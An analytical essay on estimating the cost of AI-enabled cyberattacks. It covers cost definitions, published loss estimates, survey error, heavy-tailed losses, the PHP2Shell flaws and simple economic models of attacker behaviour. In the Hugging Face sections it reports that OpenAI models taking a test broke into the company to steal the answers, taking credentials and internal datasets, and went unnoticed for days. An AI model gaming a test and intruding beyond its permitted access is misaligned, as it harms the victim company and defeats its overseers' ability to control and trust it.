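# Forecasting the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks: numerical estimates and qualitative analysis

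## The request for a number, and what it would have to measure

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system to steal from it, spy on it or stop it working. AI models can now do part of an attacker's work, such as finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them and composing messages that trick employees into giving up passwords. Forecasts of the cost of AI-enabled attacks draw on criminology, insurance, economics and the testing of AI models. They lack a reliable baseline because nobody knows precisely what cybercrime costs today, with or without AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, compared 27 estimates and found that published figures for the whole world ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

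In August 2026 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked people who worry about AI-enabled hacking to quantify their concerns. In *Act like it is science*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for a method that someone could use two or three years later to estimate the "additional cybersecurity costs" of AI break-ins. He also asked for a current estimate of those costs, to be tested against events, and allowed separate estimates for different regulatory or safety policies. Finally, he asked for a list of the shares or other assets they had sold short, meaning borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. He was responding to the alarm after an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem* reported that OpenAI later published a post-mortem on the incident.

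Cowen expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to have some cost. In April, in the Harvard Gazette's *Got personal financial, medical data you'd like to keep private?* (2026), he had expected more breaches of formerly secure systems within a year. He listed no short positions of his own, because he expected costs that the economy could absorb while shares still rose. In a follow-up post, *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?*, he asked for figures as a share of GDP and pointed to an estimate of an extra $100 billion a year worldwide, a 20 percent rise in "cyber costs". By September, in *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026), he was treating growth in insurance premiums as a rough guide to the cost.

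The $100 billion figure illustrates the difficulty. It is about a tenth of one percent of world output, but that comparison doesn't specify which losses or spending are counted. Lukosiute and colleagues use the same figure as a threshold. They put the present cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year and calculated that a 20 percent increase would add the $100 billion that some AI companies have used as a mark of catastrophic harm. They left the size of AI's actual effect to later research, so the 20 percent is not a forecast. Their $500 billion also includes more than stolen money: about $200 billion is what individuals lose, another $200 billion is what businesses lose and spend on responding, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention.

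### One firm, several costs

An example with an invented firm helps distinguish the quantities. A criminal buys stolen logins to ten companies at $400 each, pays $1,000 for computing, and spends two weeks on work he could have sold elsewhere for $5,000. His first nine attempts fail. On the tenth, he gets into the order system of a dental supplies wholesaler, locks it and demands a ransom. Attack cost means everything an attacker spends in money, labour and computing to carry out an attack, including failed attempts, so his attack cost is $10,000.

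Losses are what victims lose to attacks through theft, extortion, interrupted business, and the cost of responding. The wholesaler loses $300,000. It pays a ransom of $60,000, forgoes $150,000 of profit in the week when it cannot ship, and pays $90,000 to investigators and lawyers.

Before the attack, the firm paid $40,000 a year for security software and a part-time contractor. It now pays $100,000. Defence spending is what organisations pay to prevent, detect and contain attacks, whether or not anyone attacks them. The firm uses some of the new money to repair the flawed server and move its warehouse machines onto a separate network. These changes are examples of hardening, which means making a system harder or more expensive to attack. How much an organisation spends is only loosely related to how much it hardens its systems. Switching off an unused remote login hardens a system for almost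 nothing, while an expensive alarm service may leave it as easy to enter as before.

Economists often want a figure that combines losses and defence spending. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), written after a request from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines the cost to society as the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Indirect losses include harms that no single victim can claim, such as the business banks lose when customers stop trusting online payments. The sum excludes the attacker's own spending. Leaving indirect losses aside, the wholesaler's total is $340,000 in the year of the attack and $100,000 in a later year without an attack.

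Even researchers who agree on the idea differ over what to count. Lukosiute and colleagues class most business interruption as an indirect cost and exclude it, so their total would omit half of the wholesaler's losses. They also had to divide roughly $200 billion of worldwide cybersecurity sales between prevention and response, and they assumed an even split because they had no breakdown.

Cowen asked for *additional* costs, which must be measured against a baseline nobody can observe. The baseline is the losses and spending one would expect if AI gave attackers no further help. Uplift is the increase over the baseline in an attacker's success, speed or reach that is due to AI. Suppose the wholesaler had a 2 percent chance of such an attack in any year, and AI tools double it to 4 percent. The firm's expected losses rise from $6,000 to $12,000 a year, so AI has added $6,000, although the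 actual bill will be $300,000 in a bad year and nothing in most others. Now suppose the owner reads about AI hacking and spends an extra $60,000 a year on defence before any attack, which brings the chance back down to 2 percent. AI has then added nothing to expected losses and $60,000 a year to costs.

Counting the crimes that involved AI doesn't measure how much AI added to losses. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, and victims lost nearly $893 million to AI-enabled fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Some of those victims would presumably have lost money to fraudsters even without AI. The count also leaves out victims who didn't know their attackers had used AI.

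Lukosiute and colleagues suggest multiplying the baseline by the percentage increase due to AI. I think most economists would agree that this is the right structure, but it requires estimates of both, and their 90 percent interval for the baseline alone runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that incremental increases due to AI would not be directly detectable in such totals.

### Costs that move in opposite directions

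Claimed attacks using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose by 50 percent in 2025. Payments to the gangs fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million, as The Record reported in *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, using data from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the payments Chainalysis had traced to all the gangs together. Whether ransomware got worse that year depends on whether one is forecasting attacks, payments or economic damage.

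Ransom payments and total damage can diverge because a victim who refuses to pay still has to shut down and rebuild. In 2025, 28 percent of victims paid, a record low that Chainalysis attributes to better incident response and pressure from regulators. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses that year, the smallest figure from any source. The bureau warned that many victims leave downtime and repairs out of their reports, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026).

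Attack cost can move differently from defence spending and losses. The average price of access to a victim's network, one of the attacker's expenses, fell by more than two thirds between 2023 and 2026, from about $1,400 to $439, according to figures in The Record from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ. But Darkweb IQ also described a market flooded with cheap access of limited practical use, so the cost per *successful* attack may have fallen by much less. And if cheaper attacks prompt firms to strengthen their defences, the same change in technology can raise defence spending, reduce losses and push attack cost back up.

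Spam is the extreme case of a crime that costs society far more than it earns the criminals. Anderson and colleagues found that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. A correct forecast of the criminals' income would have missed nearly all of the cost.

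### Yearly averages and rare disasters

Cyber losses have a heavy tail: a few very large events make up much of the total. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American insurance claims with recorded losses. Half were for less than $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $5 million. The mean was above $1 million, higher than nine claims out of ten. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports a similar pattern for incidents from 2008 to 2020, with 0.17 percent of losses exceeding $1 billion and the mean again above the 90th percentile.

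A single yearly figure depends greatly on how heavy the tail is. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that had each struck at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss, and fitted a power law in which the probability density of an event of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−1.74. The chance of an event at least as large as *x* is then proportional to *x*^−0.74, so events at least ten times as large are only about 5.5 times rarer.

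If losses rise in proportion to victims, an event that does ten times the damage is only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the long-run average as the step before. If this pattern holds for events of every size, the average has no limit, and any yearly figure depends on the largest event the forecaster is willing to imagine. That assumption may well be wrong. Two other curves, under which giant events are rarer, fitted the data about equally well, and Henderson and colleagues chose the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

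They expect an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They estimate that it would cost around $200 billion, which averages about $1 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of the GovAI baseline. If AI made such a disaster twice as likely, the yearly average would rise by another $1 billion, too little to detect with any existing count. The chance of at least one within three years would rise from about 1.5 percent to about 3 percent, so the period Cowen proposed would most likely pass without such an event whether or not the risk had doubled. This may explain some of the disagreement between him and the people he was addressing, since a person can accept a modest yearly average and still fear the rare event.

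### How to judge an estimate

The same three questions apply to any evidence offered in reply to Cowen, whether it is a count of losses, a laboratory test or a market price: which quantity does it measure, how old is it when it appears, and could later events show it wrong?

The age of the data is a bigger problem than it looks, because the most recent data are also the least complete. Verizon left 2025 out of its year-by-year comparisons because 60 percent of that year's claims were still open. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) shows an apparent drop in publicly reported incidents in the last quarter of 2024, which it attributes to late reporting. Chainalysis first put ransomware payments for 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure to $892 million. It expects its 2025 total to grow to $900 million, which would turn a fall of 8 percent into a rise of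 about 1 percent. Some inputs are much older. The GovAI estimate of individual losses, published in March 2026, uses a survey from the summer of 2020, adjusted for inflation and newer kinds of fraud.

Broad forecasts are harder to test against later events than narrow ones. "AI will add $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime by 2028" covers nearly everything people care about, but the baseline is so uncertain that almost no outcome could refute it. "Chainalysis will report more than $2 billion in ransomware payments for 2028" could clearly be proved wrong, provided the forecaster says which edition of the figure counts. It leaves out downtime, defence spending and attacks that end without a ransom, and estimating the uplift from AI would also require a forecast of payments without further AI help. Cowen also invited separate estimates for different policies, but governments will follow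 only one course, so the forecasts for the others can never be tested.

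## Counts of past losses, and what they leave out

Researchers have to build a baseline from police complaints, surveys of victims, payments traced to criminals and security companies' sales. The more careful estimates follow a method that Anderson and colleagues set out in 2012, which estimates the cost of each type of offence separately.

### One offence at a time

In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated for the UK Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8 percent of GDP. Detica said companies lost £21 billion of that to espionage and the theft of business secrets. Few experts believed the £27 billion estimate, so the Ministry of Defence asked Anderson and colleagues for a study that separated known figures from reasonable estimates and guesses.

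"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" gives a British and a worldwide figure for each offence, with the year it came from, the kinds of cost it covered and a mark if it was probably too low. Where only one figure was available, the paper usually estimates the other from Britain's 5 percent share of world GDP. Phishing against bank customers cost $320 million a year worldwide, and fake antivirus software cost $97 million. Tax and welfare fraud, which are old crimes now carried out through computers, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, while payment card fraud and similar offences cost a few tens of dollars.

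Criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year from crimes that exist only because of the internet. Indirect losses and defence against those crimes cost at least ten times as much. Anderson and colleagues put worldwide spending on antivirus software at $3.4 billion, firms' general defences at $10 billion and the cost to users of cleaning infected machines at another $10 billion. Police forces worldwide spent about $400 million on cybercrime. They advised spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. Richard Clayton, a co-author, later gave a sharper contrast, with headline figures of 10 cents per person for cybercrime and about $100 per person for defence (Clayton, 2020).

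Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then, phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. The overall picture was otherwise the same. New computer crimes cost tens of cents per citizen, while defence cost tens of dollars.

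That stability is some evidence for a modest forecast, since losses per person stayed at about the same order of magnitude through seven years of rapid technical change. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because "tens of cents" covers everything from 20 cents to 90. Losses could quadruple within that range, so the estimates are too coarse to show the rise of perhaps 20 percent that Cowen asks about.

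Anderson and colleagues also declined to add up their figures, because some of the largest were extremely rough and they thought any total would be misleading once people quoted it without the caveats. Cowen wants a single number, which requires adding the figures up.

### Why published totals disagree

Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates of past losses for GovAI in March 2026. Only seven came directly from their sources. The researchers produced the other 20 by scaling up figures from surveys, complaints to the authorities, cryptocurrency payments or reports of what scammers earn. Such totals differ by a factor of ten or more, and several of the reasons have little to do with how much crime there is.

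Estimates of past losses depend partly on which crimes they count. The US National Academies distinguish cyber-dependent crimes, which target machines and data, from cyber-assisted crimes, such as fraud, that technology makes easier. Lukosiute and colleagues include both in the GovAI total because police forces already see AI-enabled fraud and because stolen data often ends up hurting people through fraud. Cowen asked about break-ins, however, and most of the $200 billion that individuals lose is fraud. Excluding that $200 billion would lower the baseline to $300 billion, so an extra $100 billion would be a rise of a third instead of a fifth.

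Other totals measure potential rather than actual losses. The RAND Corporation published three models in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Two of them leave out the probability of an attack. The second counts every asset as exposed, which RAND acknowledges includes even a cornfield. The third calculates the share of revenue each victim lost in about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, then applies those shares to whole industries. Its result is about 22 percent of world GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three totals as worst-case exposures and note that RAND had not set out to measure actual yearly losses.

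Lists of well-known incidents are also biased towards expensive ones. *Who Pays?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives ransoms of $4.4 million, $15 million and $19 million as examples of what one attack can cost. By contrast, half of the American insurance claims that Verizon studied came to less than $83,000.

Some figures are forecasts that later readers mistake for measurements. The security company eSentire announced in 2023 that cybercrime would cost the world $9.5 trillion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues found no published method for this figure. Companies that sell protection benefit from the publicity a large number brings, which is a reason to discount their figures, but honest mistakes can inflate a figure just as much. When Dutch police shut down Bredolab, a network of hijacked computers, the first claim was that it had infected 30 million machines. Anderson and colleagues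 put the real number at around 3 million. Internet providers keep changing their customers' addresses, so one machine can be counted many times.

Complaints to the police have the opposite problem, since most victims never complain. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. A former head of the centre had said that 10 to 12 percent of American victims reported. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore multiplied the recorded losses by 10, then by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's, and estimated global losses of about $630 billion. If 90 percent of losses were reported to the FBI, the same method would give $70 billion. They consider a 90 percent rate extreme, but people with large losses may well be more likely to report them, in which case multiplying by 10 overstates the total.

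The widest spread comes from an appendix on the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. Lukosiute and colleagues first multiplied an estimated 370,000 to 500,000 workers by the monthly quotas that escaped workers described, which gave $111 billion to $300 billion a year. They then reasoned that a gang should sell or ransom a worker for about what it expects that worker to earn. Using those prices, and assuming that a worker stays about a year, they got $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The top of the first range is more than 400 times the bottom of the second, although both ranges cover the same workers. They guess that the true figure lies between the two ranges, from $35 billion to $111 billion.

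### How GovAI reached $500 billion

The composite has three parts, each from a separate source, because no single source covers everything. GovAI counts only money that moves from a victim to a criminal as direct losses. It includes outside investigators, replacement equipment, legal fees and fines in response costs.

The business part starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms in 2025. Of these firms, 43 percent reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and 16 percent of those suffered a harmful outcome. The worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per firm, averaged over all firms. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to allow for each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million British firms, by 1.8 to add the public sector and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is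 about $175 billion, which they round up to $200 billion. The British government cautions against extrapolating the survey's cost figures.

The estimate of individuals' losses starts from a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Breen, Herley and Redmiles conducted in 2020. It asked about six crimes, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived, and found an average loss of $49 per adult. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation, divided it by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime, and scaled it up to 267 million American adults and then to the world economy. For prevention, they took half of yearly security sales. They put those sales at $200 billion, a midpoint of three market research figures whose methods nobody outside the research firms can check.

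All three parts depend on judgements that Lukosiute and colleagues state openly. The table changes one judgement at a time in their calculation.

| Part of the total | Central figure | Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $175 billion, rounded to $200 billion | A firm's worst incident is its only cost | $59 billion |
| Businesses | $175 billion, rounded to $200 billion | All of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an affected firm cost as much as the worst | $1.2 trillion |
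| Individuals | $207 billion, rounded to $200 billion | The six crimes make up 14 percent of cybercrime, not 30 percent | $440 billion |
| Prevention | $100 billion | Three quarters of security sales pay for prevention | $150 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues think the first of these business assumptions is much closer to the truth than the second, since a firm's worst incident probably accounts for most of its losses. The change to the individual figure is harder to dismiss. They report that the six crimes' share fell from 30 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2024, and they list 14 percent among their inputs, but their calculation uses 30 percent. Using 14 percent would make the grand total about $740 billion, which is inside their 90 percent interval but outside the narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion that they give when outlining the report. The choice of share changes the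 total by more than twice the $100 billion that AI would supposedly add.

The composite leaves out business interruption, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. It also leaves out victims' distress, the suffering of people trafficked into scam compounds, lost trust in digital systems and harm to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues think these harms may well exceed the direct costs they estimated. Damage to reputation may be the least serious omission. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* describes a study that found no significant difference between breached and unbreached firms in long-term returns or later performance, except after very large exposures such as the credit agency Equifax's. Business interruption is a more serious omission, because a factory or hospital without working computers can lose far more in a week than any ransom.

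### A few answers carry the total

Surveys can count losses that victims never reported to the police, but their estimates are weakened by how unequal losses are. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that a representative sample of people does not provide a representative sample of losses. They found that in most cybercrime surveys, the bulk of the estimate came from the unverified answers of a few respondents, sometimes only one or two.

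A researcher who surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million counts each respondent as 200,000 people. If one respondent reports a loss of $50,000, that adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The respondent may have exaggerated, typed an extra zero or later got the money back from a bank. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Underestimates are more common and harder to notice. Most samples of 1,000 contain no victim of a very rare, very large theft, so their estimates come out too low.

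The GovAI estimate uses larger samples, but it also extrapolates further from them. One person who reported a $50,000 loss in the American survey would raise the average by $5. After the adjustments for inflation, coverage, population and the world economy, that $5 adds about $21 billion to the world total. Bank and card fraud made up nearly four fifths of the $49 average, and about 1 percent of respondents had suffered it. Reports from roughly a hundred people therefore account for some $160 billion of the world total. The figure for extortion, which includes ransomware against individuals, comes from about a dozen respondents.

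The business survey has even less data. Its percentages imply that about 150 of the firms surveyed had a harmful incident, and fewer than 80 large firms answered the questions about cost. For Britain's private firms alone, the GovAI method gives about $3 billion a year. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage by itself. Much of that was presumably lost production, which GovAI excludes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a random sample of 2,180 firms will almost never include the one that suffers the year's largest attack.

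A survey that is wrong by the same proportion every year could still show a 20 percent rise in losses, but only if it were precise enough. Suppose the standard deviation of losses among harmed firms is five times the average, which may be too low for losses this unequal. With 150 harmed firms, the standard error is then about 41 percent of the average, which is too large to reliably detect a 20 percent rise. Reducing the standard error to 5 percent would take about 10,000 harmed firms, and therefore a survey of about 145,000. That would be expensive, though not obviously absurd given the sums that governments and AI companies have at stake.

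### An intrusion with no ransom

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is one of the clearest cases of an AI-enabled attack, yet it would add almost nothing to any of these counts. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI models that were taking a test broke into the company on 11 July to steal the answers, and OpenAI did not notice for several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the AI models the company offers to the public.

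Nobody stole money or demanded a ransom, so direct losses were zero. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and report the matter to the police, but it published no figure for any of this. The work would count as response costs under the GovAI definitions, but the business estimate comes from a survey of British firms, so an American company's costs could be included only through the multiplier for the rest of the world. The FBI's totals mostly leave out response costs. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which is a small job for each user and unlikely to be covered by any survey.

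It's also debatable whether this was a cybercrime, since no criminal set out to commit it. The same question arose in the 2019 study, which acknowledges having to take a view on whether to count companies' large losses from NotPetya, destructive software released by a state. Lukosiute and colleagues classify incidents by method and target, whatever the motive, so their total would presumably include unauthorised access by a runaway AI system, while an estimate based on criminals' income would not.

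On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved. OpenAI acknowledged its models' part on 21 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. A small firm without the means to reconstruct thousands of automated actions might have recorded the incident as an ordinary intrusion by unknown attackers. Hugging Face also used AI for that reconstruction, and estimated that it took hours instead of the usual days, so AI also reduced the cost of the incident.

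Even a careful investigation leaves some losses uncertain, and some intrusions go undetected for years. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the company. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign, went undetected in some American networks for up to five years. A count made in 2029 to settle Cowen's question could therefore miss a similar intrusion from 2027 and still look complete.

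### A flaw that defenders found first

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and many other systems for running websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could give an attacker full control of a server. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70 percent of websites needed the update. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped find the flaws, said that they had existed for decades and that AI models had made it substantially easier to turn them into a usable attack.

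Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that defenders had planned a coordinated announcement of the vulnerabilities, but the details leaked first. Arghire (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline.

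By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attacks, although Japan's banks had gone offline. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Successful attacks came to light within a week. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

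Most of the cost in those first days fell on organisations that nobody had broken into. A bank that switches off its website for a day loses business, which GovAI classes as an indirect cost and leaves out. GovAI's definition of defence includes the time technicians spend updating servers, but its figure comes from the sales of security companies, so it excludes updates that firms do themselves. Anderson and colleagues put the cost of producing fixes for flawed software at an illustrative $1 billion a year worldwide. They left out the cost of installing the fixes, though they noted that restarting Google's workstations once after an update cost the company over $1 million in lost work. If a million operators each spent three hours on the PHP update at $50 an hour, the labour would come to $150 million, and the totals described so far would include hardly any of it.

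The counts also leave out the benefit of the repairs. Criminals can no longer enter a repaired server this way, but nobody can count the break-ins this prevented. In a year when AI finds many old flaws, a complete count of costs would rise even if the repairs prevented larger losses later. The repair work also continued for weeks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix.

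In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (December 2026) asked whether the profession had overreacted to "Black October". Low losses alone can't answer that, because either a false alarm or a successful emergency effort would produce them. Better evidence would come from the many servers that were still running outdated versions of PHP in October. If attackers mostly left those alone too, the flaws were probably hard to exploit in practice and the shutdowns cost more than they saved. If attackers broke into them in large numbers, the rush was justified. Somebody could count these break-ins, though intruders may have left hidden access on some servers that the owners won't discover until 2027 or later.

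### Which losses belong to AI

The PHP breaches also show why it is hard to attribute a loss to AI. Suppose the hackers who reached the government-linked network used no AI. Someone counting attacks in which the attacker used AI would leave that breach out. Someone measuring uplift would probably include it, because the flaws had been there for decades and researchers turned them into a usable attack with AI's help. But human researchers might have done the same without AI in 2028. In that case AI brought the loss forward by two years, and an accurate estimate of its effect would subtract the loss from the 2028 total.

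The Hugging Face attack is much easier to classify, since without AI there would have been no attack. Most cases will be less clear than either. A fraudster who writes messages with a chatbot may send more of them, deceive a larger share of the recipients, or finish work earlier. Only the first two increase losses. The victim usually sees a single message and can't tell which happened.

Lukosiute and colleagues express total damage as a sum over types of crime. For each type, they multiply the number of potential victims by the share who become victims and by the average loss. AI could raise the share of victims through automated targeting, and it could raise the average loss by helping intruders find the most valuable data quickly. It could also create new types of crime, which would add terms to the sum. Because the share of victims and the average loss are multiplied, a 9.5 percent rise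 in each would raise damage by about 20 percent, yet either rise alone would be smaller than the year-to-year movement of most of these series.

Comparing totals from before and after capable AI doesn't solve the problem, because too much else changes. The six crimes in the American survey fell from 30 percent of cybercrime to 14 percent in five years, partly because cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew fast. AI may have contributed to some of that growth, but nobody knows how much. A better method would compare crimes in which AI helps a lot with crimes in which it helps little. But criminals can switch from one group to the other, and a fall in the second group might then be mistaken for an effect of AI on the first.

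For these reasons, Lukosiute and colleagues recommend watching for narrower signs: traces of AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour that fraud operations use. For example, if chatbots take over the work of scam compounds, gangs might traffic fewer people while fraud victims lose as much as before. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then periodically judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given type of crime by, say, 20 percent. This seems more promising than waiting for a rise in total losses, and the signs could appear within months. However, they would show only that criminals had adopted AI, and the panel would still have to estimate how much that adoption had cost victims.

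## Economic theory: why cheaper attacks do not mean proportionate losses

A criminal who works for money attacks a target when the chance of success, *p*, multiplied by the payoff, *V*, exceeds the attack cost, *c*. If AI makes attacks ten times cheaper, more targets meet this condition, but the new targets have the least to steal. Losses may therefore rise much less than tenfold.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, averages the payoff over all attacks, including failed ones, and counts the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He argues that cost is the main limit on cybercrime. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This might occasionally get an attacker into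 a bank account, but finding out the dogs' names for a million people would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

### A tenfold fall in attack cost

In a hypothetical economy, the number of firms worth more than *V* dollars to an attacker is 1 billion divided by *V*, and no firm is worth more than $1 billion. About 1,000 firms are worth more than $1 million, and about 10,000 more than $100,000. Attackers try each firm only once, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and a successful attacker gains exactly what the victim loses.

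Attackers can expect to take 1 percent of a firm's value, so an attempt that costs $10,000 pays only against firms worth more than $1 million. About 1,000 firms are that large. Together they are worth $6.9 billion, so expected losses are $69 million. If the cost falls to $1,000, about 10,000 firms are worth attacking. Their combined value is $9.2 billion, so expected losses are $92 million. Attackers make ten times as many attempts, but expected losses rise by only a third.

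Losses rise only slightly because the 9,000 newly attacked firms are worth only about $256,000 each on average. In this economy, the firms in each tenfold size range are together worth $2.3 billion, so each tenfold fall in attack cost adds $23 million to losses. If small firms held a larger share of the wealth, cheaper attacks would add more to losses.

If firms respond with hardening that halves the chance of success to 0.5 percent, a $1,000 attempt pays only against firms worth more than $200,000. About 5,000 firms remain worth attacking, and losses fall to $43 million. But if the hardening costs $50 million, losses and defence spending total $93 million, almost the same as the $92 million firms would have lost without it.

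Real attackers usually gain much less than their victims lose. The dental wholesaler's ransom was a fifth of its loss. If attackers always collected that share, the same fall in attack cost would raise losses from $53 million to $76 million. The increase is still $23 million, but from a lower base.

Some attackers don't need a profit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses but collected only about $250,000. The US government attributed it to North Korea, whose motive remains unclear. The models that broke into Hugging Face weren't seeking money. The profit condition predicts such attacks poorly, and they may include some of the most damaging.

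For criminals who do want money, much of the cost is in choosing whom to attack. Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts, in a population where one target in 10,000 would be profitable. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attacks requiring work on each victim are profitable only if a few victims are very valuable and the attacker can identify them. An AI system that reads public records and writes a tailored message for a few cents could make this work cheap enough to do for almost every potential victim.

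### Ten attempts instead of one

The small rise in losses depends heavily on the assumption that attackers try each firm only once. An attempt worth making once is worth repeating if failure doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Human attackers often stop because their time is scarce, or because a method that failed once will probably fail again. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) points out that self-spreading programs and networks of hijacked computers repeat the same technique, so their attempts against any one target usually all succeed or all fail. AI agents might be creative enough to make every attempt different.

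Suppose attackers can make up to ten independent attempts on each firm instead of one, and stop when one succeeds. Their chance of breaking in rises from 1 percent to 9.6 percent. The same firms are still worth attacking, because each extra attempt has the same cost and expected payoff as the first.

| Cost per attempt | Success per attempt | Attempts per firm | Firms worth attacking | Expected losses |
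|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | $69 million |
| $1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10,000 | $92 million |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 5,000 | $43 million |
| $1,000 | 1% | up to 10 | 10,000 | $881 million |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | up to 10 | 5,000 | $416 million |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | up to 10 | 1,000 | $69 million |

If AI cuts the price of an attempt to a tenth and attackers use the savings to try ten times, losses rise almost thirteenfold, from $69 million to $881 million. If the ten attempts all succeed or fail together, losses are only $92 million. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much attacks cost and how much AI agents vary them. Hardening also becomes more valuable, as the $50 million programme that barely broke even against single attempts prevents $465 million in losses against repeated ones.

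The last row of the table shows the effect of adding one more defence. Lohn supposes that an attacker must get past *n* independent defences, each failing with probability *q*. One attempt succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ, and at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*ⁿ)ᴺ. The 1 percent chance in the example could represent two defences that each fail one time in ten. A third such defence would cut the chance to 0.1 percent and bring losses back to $69 million, even though attempts are cheaper and more numerous. Lohn concludes that a small increase in the number of defences can offset an exponential increase in attacks.

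That conclusion is encouraging, but it depends on defences failing independently. One stolen administrator's password may defeat several at once. The number of extra defences needed also isn't always small. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time give five attackers a combined 0.1 percent chance of a breach. Offsetting a millionfold rise in attacks would take about 17 more defences. Lohn acknowledges that each added defence may slow work, annoy users or cost money.

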